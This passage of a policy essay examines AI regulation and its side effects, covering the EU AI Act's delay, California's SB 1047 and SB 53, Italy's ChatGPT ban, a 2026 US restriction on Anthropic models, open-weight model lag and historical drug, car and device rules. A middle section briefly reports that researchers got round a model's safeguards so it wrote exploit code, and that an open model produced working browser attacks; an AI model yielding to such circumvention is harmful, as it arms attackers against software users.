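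California's revenue threshold puts a well-funded laboratory with few customers in the tier with fewer duties, however capable its models are. Because the law counts the previous calendar year's revenue, a fast-growing company can also have a leading model for up to a year while subject only to the basic duties.

The European relief for open models removes only some documentation duties, and only if the licence is free and open. The Commission's guidance excludes licences that require some commercial users to make a separate agreement. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement from large businesses that sell access to models. K3 therefore probably does not qualify, and it would lose the relief anyway if it poses systemic risk. The lighter duties are unlikely to explain why Moonshot publishes its weights, since it also published K2's in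 July 2025, before the duties began.

Foreign companies come under both laws if they release models there, but they can decline to. Meta, the best-known example, said in 2024 that it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The licence for its Llama 3.2 multimodal models gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built on them. Press reports at the time traced the dispute mainly to data protection law, which limits how companies can train on Europeans' data. Meta's statement is direct testimony that regulation led it to withhold models, but it is unknown whether European developers then moved to riskier ones.

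### A proposal for approval before release

A much heavier rule was under discussion in 2024. *Certified Safe* (2024) set out in detail how a regulator could approve the most capable models, taking as its template the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It cited the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. The process had four steps:

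1. A firm that plans to train a model above a large compute threshold applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the timetable and the capabilities it expects, and the regulator checks its safety and security measures.
2. While the firm trains the model under monitoring, the two sides write a list of requirements, and the firm designs an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the firm runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
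4. If the model passes, the regulator issues conditions for its use and for keeping it safe afterwards.

The proposal also listed five difficulties. Firms might deploy a model without permission, for example by using it internally. Writing a complete list of requirements would be hard, as would designing experiments that reliably test them. A compute threshold might cover safe models. The process might slow American innovation.

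The first difficulty is that requiring approval at release would make private use more attractive, which could move activity outside the rule. A company could keep its best model to itself and sell what the model produces, such as software, instead of access to the model. That may be why *Certified Safe* puts its first checkpoint before training begins.

Neither the EU nor the United States has adopted such a scheme. Testing before release has spread, but in the US it is largely voluntary. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day cyber review before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June essay, endorsing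 binding tests with a government power to block unsafe releases.

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator that every AI service must complete before it opens to the public. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. They conclude that review before deployment can coexist with a fast-moving industry, and the strength of Chinese models supports this. But the Chinese review focuses heavily on political and other content, which is easier to test than whether a model could help build a weapon. There is also no way to know how fast the industry would have grown without the review.

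### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy is the only case with a proper comparison group. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the lack of an age check and of a legal basis for training on the data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

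In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the first days after the ban. They collected hourly records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. They then compared the change in output in Italy with the change elsewhere, the difference-in-differences method that Rogers used for medical devices. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered.

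The two economists also looked at Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries whose figures had tracked Italy's before the ban. Relative to this benchmark, the use of tools for getting around the block rose significantly after the ban. Many developers had probably found a way back to ChatGPT within days.

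The result on output is less settled than the first version suggests. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 users. For a short time after the ban, less experienced developers in Italy wrote more and better code than before, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

This is causal evidence for part of the third premise, since the ban came without warning and users visibly got around it. However, they were still using ChatGPT, which was no more dangerous when reached from an apparent address abroad than it had been in March. Evasion could therefore make the ban useless but not self-defeating. The ban could have been self-defeating if users had switched to a worse chatbot, but the study did not measure this. The ban also shows little about effects over time, because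 it ended after four weeks, when OpenAI changed its service and the authority let it return.

### The June 2026 restriction and Kimi K3

The United States restricted two models for a shorter time in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered it to end access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

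Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With certain prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and reported that many less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit.

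The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests for help with code more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had faced a milder restriction, with the government asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

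If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed a model with strong safeguards while others that could do the same thing stayed available. That supports the second premise for this one capability, though Anthropic had an interest in the result. The order was also unusual because the government applied it after release, without a published standard, and did not tell Anthropic what evidence would satisfy it. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

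Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July, the date it had promised on the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (*Kimi-K3*, 2026). This strong open-weight Chinese model arrived about six weeks after an American restriction on closed models. The order of events does not show that the restriction led to the release, and several facts count against a strong link. The controls had ended 16 days before the announcement. A model of this size takes months to develop, so Moonshot must have started well before the restriction of 12 June. The company had also been publishing weights for at least a year.

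Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that other releases were responses to the order. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 the day after it and promoted the model's borderless access, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Developers can't build a model overnight, so the order can at most have changed the timing and marketing of these releases.

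It may still have moved customers, which would matter more for displacement. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, when price was presumably the main attraction. A sudden change in the weekly figures for customers outside the United States, with no similar change inside, would be better evidence that it moved customers.

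### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Displacement to open-weight models matters more if they are nearly as capable as closed ones. Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, based on when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses its own index of many benchmarks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures only cyber abilities, and *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

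| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | about 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
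| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open models, perhaps because developers tune the models to questions they can see. The estimates all put the lag at months, not years, and show no clear trend, although AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from an earlier 6 to 10 months. Even if the lag stays the same in months, the difference in ability can grow when the leading models improve faster.

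These figures have an unexpected implication for the fourth premise, that the gap between the regulated and the less regulated form lasts. The capability gap stays small, so a safeguard that works only on closed models delays the spread of a dangerous ability by perhaps half a year. Fable 5's safeguards include filters that run on the host's servers, but someone who downloads an open model can run it without them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes, which had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. This result measures what an open model can do and does not count actual attacks.

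The AI Act applies to Moonshot if it places Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on the European market, and the Commission could fine the company or restrict the model. But an order against Moonshot would not delete the copies that others hold. When Willison wrote about K3 on the day its weights appeared, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 for all its users at once.

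Post-market oversight therefore works much less well for open-weight models, and testing has to happen before release to do much good. This supports some form of approval, but it is also a reason to doubt that one country's approval would be enough.

### When weak rules backfire

A rule can also reduce safety by requiring too little. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a game-theoretic model, in which each party chooses its best response to the others, to show how this could happen. Their paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in July 2026.

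The players are a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a field such as medicine. Before either invests, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either of them. The generalist then invests in performance and safety. The specialist starts from the levels the generalist reached, adds its own investment and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. Either can walk away if it would lose money, and then neither earns anything.

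In their simplest example, each unit of performance or safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, which the players split equally. Adding an amount *x* of safety costs a player *x*², so each further improvement costs more than the last. The cost of performance rises in the same way, and in this example adding performance doesn't affect the cost of safety.

With no rule, a player earns half of the safety it adds, so adding *x* gains it *x*/2 − *x*², which is largest at *x* = 0.25. The generalist and the specialist each add 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. The same calculation applies to performance, and each player's total payoff is 0.375.

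Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it already reaches. The generalist can now stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 regardless. Before the rule, the generalist earned 0.25 from safety at a cost of 0.0625, for a net 0.1875. If it invests nothing, it earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost. So it stops investing, the specialist does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

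Without the floor, this strategy fails because the specialist would add only 0.25 and the generalist would earn just 0.125 from safety. The floor guarantees that the specialist will do the work. In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. The table gives the outcomes for several floors, calculated with the same formulas.

| Floor on generalist | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
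|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| none | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| none | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.538 | 0.048 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A strong floor on the specialist alone raises safety, but it leaves the specialist with about an eighth of its original payoff. If the floor were above 0.75, the specialist would quit unless the generalist started contributing again. Small device makers have a similar complaint, that rules fall on them while the companies behind general models carry on as before.

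With floors of 0.5 and 1.0, safety doubles and both players earn about 17% more than with no rule. Both can gain from a rule that only removes options because each pays the full cost of its own effort but keeps half the revenue, so without the rule both invest less than would be best for them jointly. They can't fix this by promising to do more, because once the generalist has built 0.5, the specialist earns most by stopping at 0.75. The generalist foresees this and won't build 0.5 in the first place. Floors on both players make the higher investment binding.

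Laufer and colleagues prove that this backfiring occurs in every game of this kind with quadratic costs, if both players would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. That condition fails if safety makes performance much more expensive. Some floors still backfired when the players negotiated their shares of the revenue, under each of the three bargaining methods tested in 49,686 simulated games. A floor on the generalist alone never backfires, but low floors on both players can.

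The model has serious limits as a guide to actual laws. It treats safety as a single number and studies mainly one generalist and one specialist, with no competitors. It assumes that a specialist can always build on the safety it receives, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a model can damage its safeguards. Its argument also depends on customers paying for safety, because otherwise there is no voluntary investment for a weak rule to displace. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure any existing law.

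The safety floors in actual laws also differ from the ones that backfire, which are weak floors on downstream firms, set at or below the safety those firms would reach anyway. Device law does put its duties on a downstream firm, the company that sells a health product, but it usually requires more clinical evidence than firms would gather on their own. A general-purpose developer also sells to thousands of firms in many fields, so a floor in one field gives it little reason to cut safety for all of them. SB 53 puts its duties on the developer of the general model. The AI Act has duties for both developers and downstream firms, though those on high-risk uses start later than those on models. A downstream rule that merely wrote existing practice into law would be closer to the case that backfires.

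## How strict rules come to be weakened or left unenforced

A strict rule can become less effective even if no developer moves outside its scope. The regulator may apply it to only a few products, or legislators may postpone or rewrite it. Either would leave much of the activity unregulated in practice, which would support the fourth premise, that the gap between regulated and less regulated forms lasts or grows.

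### Overregulation and underregulation

The first paradox in Sunstein's 1990 article is that overregulation produces underregulation. His main examples were toxic substances. By then, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had regulated seven toxic air pollutants and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers workplaces, had regulated ten toxic substances, while hundreds of others were candidates for regulation.

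The Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, required the EPA to limit each air pollutant it listed as hazardous to a level that protected health with "an ample margin of safety", and did not mention cost. Read literally, this would require zero emissions of any substance that may cause cancer at any dose, which could close whole industries. Firms that faced such a limit had a strong reason to fight it in court, so the EPA needed years of evidence for each pollutant. Officials who thought the result absurd could avoid it by not listing a pollutant or by enforcing its limit half-heartedly. The EPA therefore set very strict limits for a few substances and none for the rest. In 1990 American industry was still releasing more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants a year, according to the EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

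Sunstein drew on the policy scholar John Mendeloff, who had studied OSHA. In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), Mendeloff argued that there was both too much regulation and too little, and that the excess was one reason for the shortage. He thought OSHA should set less strict limits for many more chemicals.

An invented example shows how moderate limits could save more lives than strict ones. Suppose that 100 chemicals each kill 10 workers a year, and that an agency has 100 staff-years to spend. A strict limit takes 10 staff-years to prepare and defend, and prevents 9 of the 10 deaths. A moderate limit takes 2 staff-years and prevents 5. The agency can issue 10 strict limits, which prevent 90 deaths a year, or 50 moderate ones, which prevent 250. Strict limits would prevent more deaths only if a moderate one took more than about 5.6 staff-years.

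OSHA tried something like this in 1989, when it set new or tighter limits for 376 substances in a single rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the risk was significant and the limit feasible. Even moderate limits can therefore be hard to defend, and part of the shortage of limits came from what courts required rather than from how strict the limits were.

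Congress took a different route with air pollution in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act to name more than 100 pollutants that the EPA had to regulate. The amendments based the limits on available technology (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*). This stronger law ended a two-decade shortage of standards, and by the mid-2000s the EPA had issued nearly a hundred for different industries, many of them late. This fits Sunstein's account, since far more regulation followed a more workable test. But Congress also took away the EPA's freedom to leave pollutants off the list, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

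Sunstein's paradox applies less readily to pre-market approval, the kind of rule that critics of AI regulation worry about most. Substances had no limit until the EPA or OSHA set one, so firms could carry on when the agencies did nothing, whereas a drug stays off the market until its regulator approves it. Approval rules may delay or prevent useful products, but a slow agency doesn't leave those products unregulated.

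### How the US auto safety regulator turned to recalls

Congress gave the federal government power over car safety in 1966, mainly so that it could set standards that would force carmakers to develop safer technology. The power to order recalls was almost an afterthought. By the mid-1980s, NHTSA, the federal car safety agency, was issuing few significant standards and relying on recalls, according to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 history of the agency.

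They trace the change to American legal culture, which they describe as hostile to general rules imposed in advance and friendly to penalties afterwards. Courts decided ten challenges to NHTSA's rules in the agency's first decade, and NHTSA lost six. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a device was practicable, but such evidence hardly existed for devices that carmakers had not yet adopted. For recalls, NHTSA had to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, even if nobody had crashed.

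The public also turned against a US car safety rule. In 1972 a court sent back part of NHTSA's rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency had not described its crash-test dummies precisely enough. The ruling left in place an alternative, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Carmakers fitted it to 1974 models, but drivers hated it. Congress banned it in 1974, although safety advocates estimated it could save 10,000 lives a year. The same law strengthened NHTSA's recall powers.

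The seat belt interlock was partly the industry's own preference, which complicates what looks like the clearest case of a strict rule provoking a political reaction that weakened regulation. NHTSA at first resisted the interlock, while Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, championed it. The agency added it to the rule under political pressure after Ford executives met President Nixon, and the device went on to badly damage NHTSA's standing.

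The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputes how much the courts contributed to the decline in NHTSA's rulemaking. In *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), he told a Senate subcommittee that the agency issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before its 1972 court defeats. Proposed rules fell sharply only after Congress banned the interlock in October 1974. He also points to a shrinking budget, a recession, and the tendency of new agencies to write fewer rules once the basic ones are in place. Courts had decided only 23 challenges to auto safety rules since 1967, and NHTSA had won 61% of them outright.

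Mashaw and Harfst reply that a low number of lawsuits may itself be a sign of retreat. When NHTSA began issuing more rules again around 2000, most of them required technology that carmakers were already installing, so the industry had little reason to sue over those. The number of rules is also a poor measure of how much they demand. In an agency study of 2001 cars, about 98% of the cost of safety standards came from standards already in force for 1974 models or from later upgrades to two of them, but one of those upgrades, the airbag requirement, accounted for nearly half the cost.

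Coglianese's timing does not fit well with a sudden collapse after the court defeats. Mashaw and Harfst are more persuasive about the content of the rules. Neither account treats strictness as the only cause, and Congress's reaction to one unpopular device probably mattered at least as much as how strict the rules were overall.

The shift to recalls may have weakened protection, since recalls address vehicle defects and a 2008 study attributed only 2.4% of crashes to the condition of the vehicle. Mashaw and Harfst think the long delay in requiring airbags may have led to avoidable deaths. But deaths per mile kept falling throughout, and NHTSA estimated that nearly three-quarters of the fall in the occupant death rate between 1960 and 2002 would have happened without the safety technologies it studied.

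### The delay of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them before they began. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the result on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

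| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The final law also trimmed some duties. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Machinery makers will follow AI requirements written into their own sector's law. The Commission had also proposed dropping the duty to register systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk despite their area of use, but legislators kept a simpler version of it.

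The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to comply and of the national bodies that supervise and certify them, which made compliance more expensive than expected. These problems resulted partly from the Act's ambition, since it depended on detailed standards that nobody had written when it passed. But missing the deadline for those standards was a failure of preparation, and a strict law with finished standards might have started on time.

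Lobbying and politics also played a part. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed delays of 12 and 16 months. When the Council announced the final vote, it attributed the law to a broader drive for competitiveness, which has produced ten packages simplifying rules in fields from agriculture to defence. A campaign that broad can't be a reaction to the strictness of the AI Act alone. American officials were also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules.

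The delay lengthens the gap and, in one respect, may make it permanent. A company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems launched during the extra months therefore gain the kind of exemption that Sunstein criticised for old cars. The exemption will matter less for software that changes often than for AI inside a lift or a medical scanner.

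### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission had also proposed a directive in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order the maker of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the maker had broken certain duties, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the maker showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement".

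*When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) reports that France led the opposition among national governments, saying in October 2024 that the directive did not seem justified. Several countries objected that their courts had no comparable way of ordering disclosure. The withdrawal coincided with the Paris AI summit, where the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked further regulation. Axel Voss, the German member of Parliament responsible for the directive, said that the withdrawal would benefit only the large technology companies.

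This episode gives the critics little support, because the directive was not a precautionary rule. It would have strengthened liability for harm that had already occurred, which Thierer and others prefer to requiring approval beforehand. Voss and a colleague later wrote that legislators had removed safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the directive would supply them. If so, the EU gave up some precautionary safeguards in return for liability rules, then gave up part of those rules as well.

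Nannini argues that the withdrawal will hurt small European firms, which must now deal with 27 national liability systems. The argument is plausible but rests on policy analysis, not measured effects. The EU's revised product liability law, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap but does not cover harms such as discrimination.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

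California's SB 1047 would have gone much further than SB 53, the law the state eventually adopted. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which deals with transparency and incident reports.

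The strict parts of SB 1047 clearly attracted opposition. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, as did several of California's members of Congress. Anthropic, which judged that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm, endorsed the later SB 53. Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 were different. He said that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models went unchecked. These objections concern which models a rule should cover, so they would apply to a lenient rule as well.

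Advances in AI also changed some minds. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, he explained that new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had impressed him. So both the softer text and the stronger technology helped SB 53, and two bills are too few to show how much each contributed.

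Because SB 1047 never took effect, California went from having no law of this kind to having a light one, rather than weakening a strict one. Whether the bill's failure deprived the state of a stronger law or made a lighter one possible depends on what the legislature would have passed if nobody had proposed the strict version.

### Light rules followed by disasters

Light rules don't necessarily last either. In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test the product for safety. The following year Congress passed a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could then sell the drug if the FDA raised no objection in time.

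Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea, led to the next tightening. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects, mostly in countries where the drug was sold. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had held up the application by asking for more evidence, but the manufacturer still gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, which the law barely controlled. In October 1962 Congress passed the effectiveness law that the economist Sam Peltzman later studied. The law also required companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug.

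Medical devices followed a similar course. A.H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, in 1971. The FDA had no power to review it before it went on sale, and more than two million American women used it. It caused serious pelvic infections, and some women died. Robins stopped selling it in 1974, and in 1976 Congress passed the law that divides devices into three classes by risk. Lawsuits eventually drove Robins into bankruptcy, but only after women had been injured.

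These disasters were not the only cause of the laws that followed. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over its prices, and his bill was in trouble before the thalidomide story broke. The bill's new requirement was proof that a drug works, although thalidomide's main problem was safety. In 1970, before the Dalkon Shield reached the market, a government committee had recommended classifying medical devices by risk. In both cases the disaster gave momentum to existing proposals and shaped a law that might have looked different in calmer times.

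The Digital Omnibus postponed duties that had not yet applied, but it also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent and those that create child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe links the ban on non-consensual images to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The bans can also cover a general-purpose image tool if such output is foreseeable and the maker lacks adequate safeguards.

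Given this history, the realistic alternative to a strict rule now may be light rules until many people are hurt, and then a strict law that legislators write in a hurry. Critics of precaution usually compare the strict rule with light rules that last instead. The strict laws of 1962 and 1976 have also endured. The FDA has since eased many requirements, for example by moving devices to less strict classes, but companies still have to prove that new drugs work.

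### The American federal turn of 2026

The United States moved towards more oversight in 2026 without a strict rule to react against. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. That December he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

In September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Some of these companies had opposed SB 1047, which would have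 required yearly outside audits.

The most likely reason for the change is that models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which was also the subject of the government's voluntary review in June. A voluntary accord can collapse when a company or a president loses interest, and nobody yet knows what the auditors will examine or publish. Still, a government that took office opposed to AI rules came to want supervision within two years, so deregulation was no more permanent than the strict rules it replaced.

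### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

Supporters of light rules often hope that they will lead to stronger ones. A reporting duty creates an office with staff who understand the industry, and the reports may reveal dangers that persuade legislators to act. People may also find a second rule less alarming than the first. Others fear that companies and politicians will instead point to a weak law as proof that the problem is solved.

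Ball also worries that early rules are hard to undo and limit later choices. He told Wiblin that regulation "invites path dependency". Rules based on training compute, for instance, might entrench the wrong measure of danger or damage open-weight development before anyone knows whether society needs it. He would begin with modest measures that would be useful under many different futures. Supporters of light rules want something similar, but unlike them, he doesn't treat a stronger law as the goal.

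Psychological research on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, which tests whether people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, offers little help here. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, and the studies were of individuals, not legislatures.

Congress strengthened American drug law in steps, controlling labels in 1906, then requiring evidence of safety in 1938 and of effectiveness in 1962. This fits the hopeful view, but the last two steps each followed a disaster, so the earlier law may only have supplied an agency ready to take on new powers. Car safety fits the pessimistic view better. NHTSA required what carmakers were already doing, which satisfied Congress's demands for new rules while avoiding conflict with the industry. Mashaw and Harfst consider the safety gains from those rules modest and perhaps illusory.

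For AI, the first useful evidence may come from California's SB 53. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents that developers report, and its technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide which developers the law covers. The light approach has also spread to New York, where the governor signed a similar law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

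## The counterargument that regulation shapes which innovations succeed

Critics of strict rules usually measure the damage by counting patents, product launches and firms. Defenders answer that rules also affect which products firms develop and whether people trust those products enough to buy them, so a market with fewer products can be worth more to its users. If they are right, approval has a benefit to weigh against the costs in the first premise. Approval may also draw people towards the regulated form of a product, which would weaken the third premise.

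### Approval as a signal of quality

Patients can't tell from the packet whether a drug works, and they often can't tell after taking it either, because many illnesses improve on their own. So they may buy less, or wait until others have tried the product. In a 2010 article, the political scientists Daniel Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff argued that approval solves part of this problem by screening out the worst products, which makes people more willing to try new ones. Anyone who assumes that demand would be the same without approval will therefore overstate its economic cost.

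Suppose ten treatments are on the market and six of them work. A working treatment is worth $100 to a buyer, and a useless one does $100 of harm through side effects and lost time. Buyers who can't tell them apart expect a random choice to be worth 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20, so nobody buys at $30. Suppose that review then removes three of the four useless treatments and, because of its cost, one of the six that work. The expected value rises to about $67, so people will buy even if the cost of review raises the price to $50. Sales rise from zero even though the number of products falls from ten to six.

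The result depends on what share of treatments were useless before the review. If only one in ten were useless, buyers would expect $80 of value without a review and would gain $50 at the $30 price. A perfect review would raise the value to $100 and the price to $50, so buyers would still gain $50.

Insurers, hospitals and brands can also signal quality, so government approval is most useful where those signals are poor and buyers learn little from their own experience. The evidence for AI is mixed. Permits may have helped Waymo win riders' trust, but millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health even though the FDA has not reviewed it. Hospitals may be more cautious because they are responsible for the software they buy.

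### What longer trials did for heart stents

The best test of whether approval provides information comes from coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the American and European markets from 2004 to 2013. European assessors checked only that a stent was safe and performed as its maker claimed. The FDA also required proof that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. Most makers therefore launched in Europe first.

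Grennan and Town collected monthly stent prices and quantities from a large number of hospitals, and the results and timing of clinical trials. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, though they made up only 23% of the stents implanted in Europe. The others reached the United States ten months later on average. In return, Americans had much better evidence. About 85% of FDA-approved stents had a published trial, with an average of 1,313 patients, compared with 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, whose trials averaged 280 patients.

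To isolate the value of that evidence, the two economists looked only at European hospitals and compared stents that were in trials for American approval with stents that weren't. At launch, the stents in trials were better on average, but doctors seemed equally uncertain about both groups. Over the following months, use of the stents in trials rose and became steadier, while use of the others did not, probably because European doctors learned from the American trials as results came in. Manufacturers chose which stents to put into trials, so this isn't a true experiment, but the similar starting uncertainty makes it hard to explain the difference by selection alone.

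Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate the best amount of testing. The table gives some of the model's results with the range of stents on the market held constant. The surplus is the combined gain to patients and makers from each stent.

| Trials required | Share of potential patients who get a stent | Surplus per stent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $5,776 |
| The European requirement | 24.0% | $6,103 |
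| 12 months more | 27.9% | $6,238 |
| 24 months more | 29.7% | $6,304 |

More testing makes doctors more willing to use stents, as Carpenter's argument predicts. The first row is the least reliable because every market in the data had some testing.

Longer trials also make patients wait for each new stent and cost its maker about $1.6 million a month, so some makers give up. After accounting for these drawbacks, the best trials were 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, with a standard error of two to four months. The actual American delay was 10 months for all stents and 17 months for those that release a drug. In the model, American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one, and adopting trials of the best length would have raised Europe's total surplus by 3.9–6.3%.

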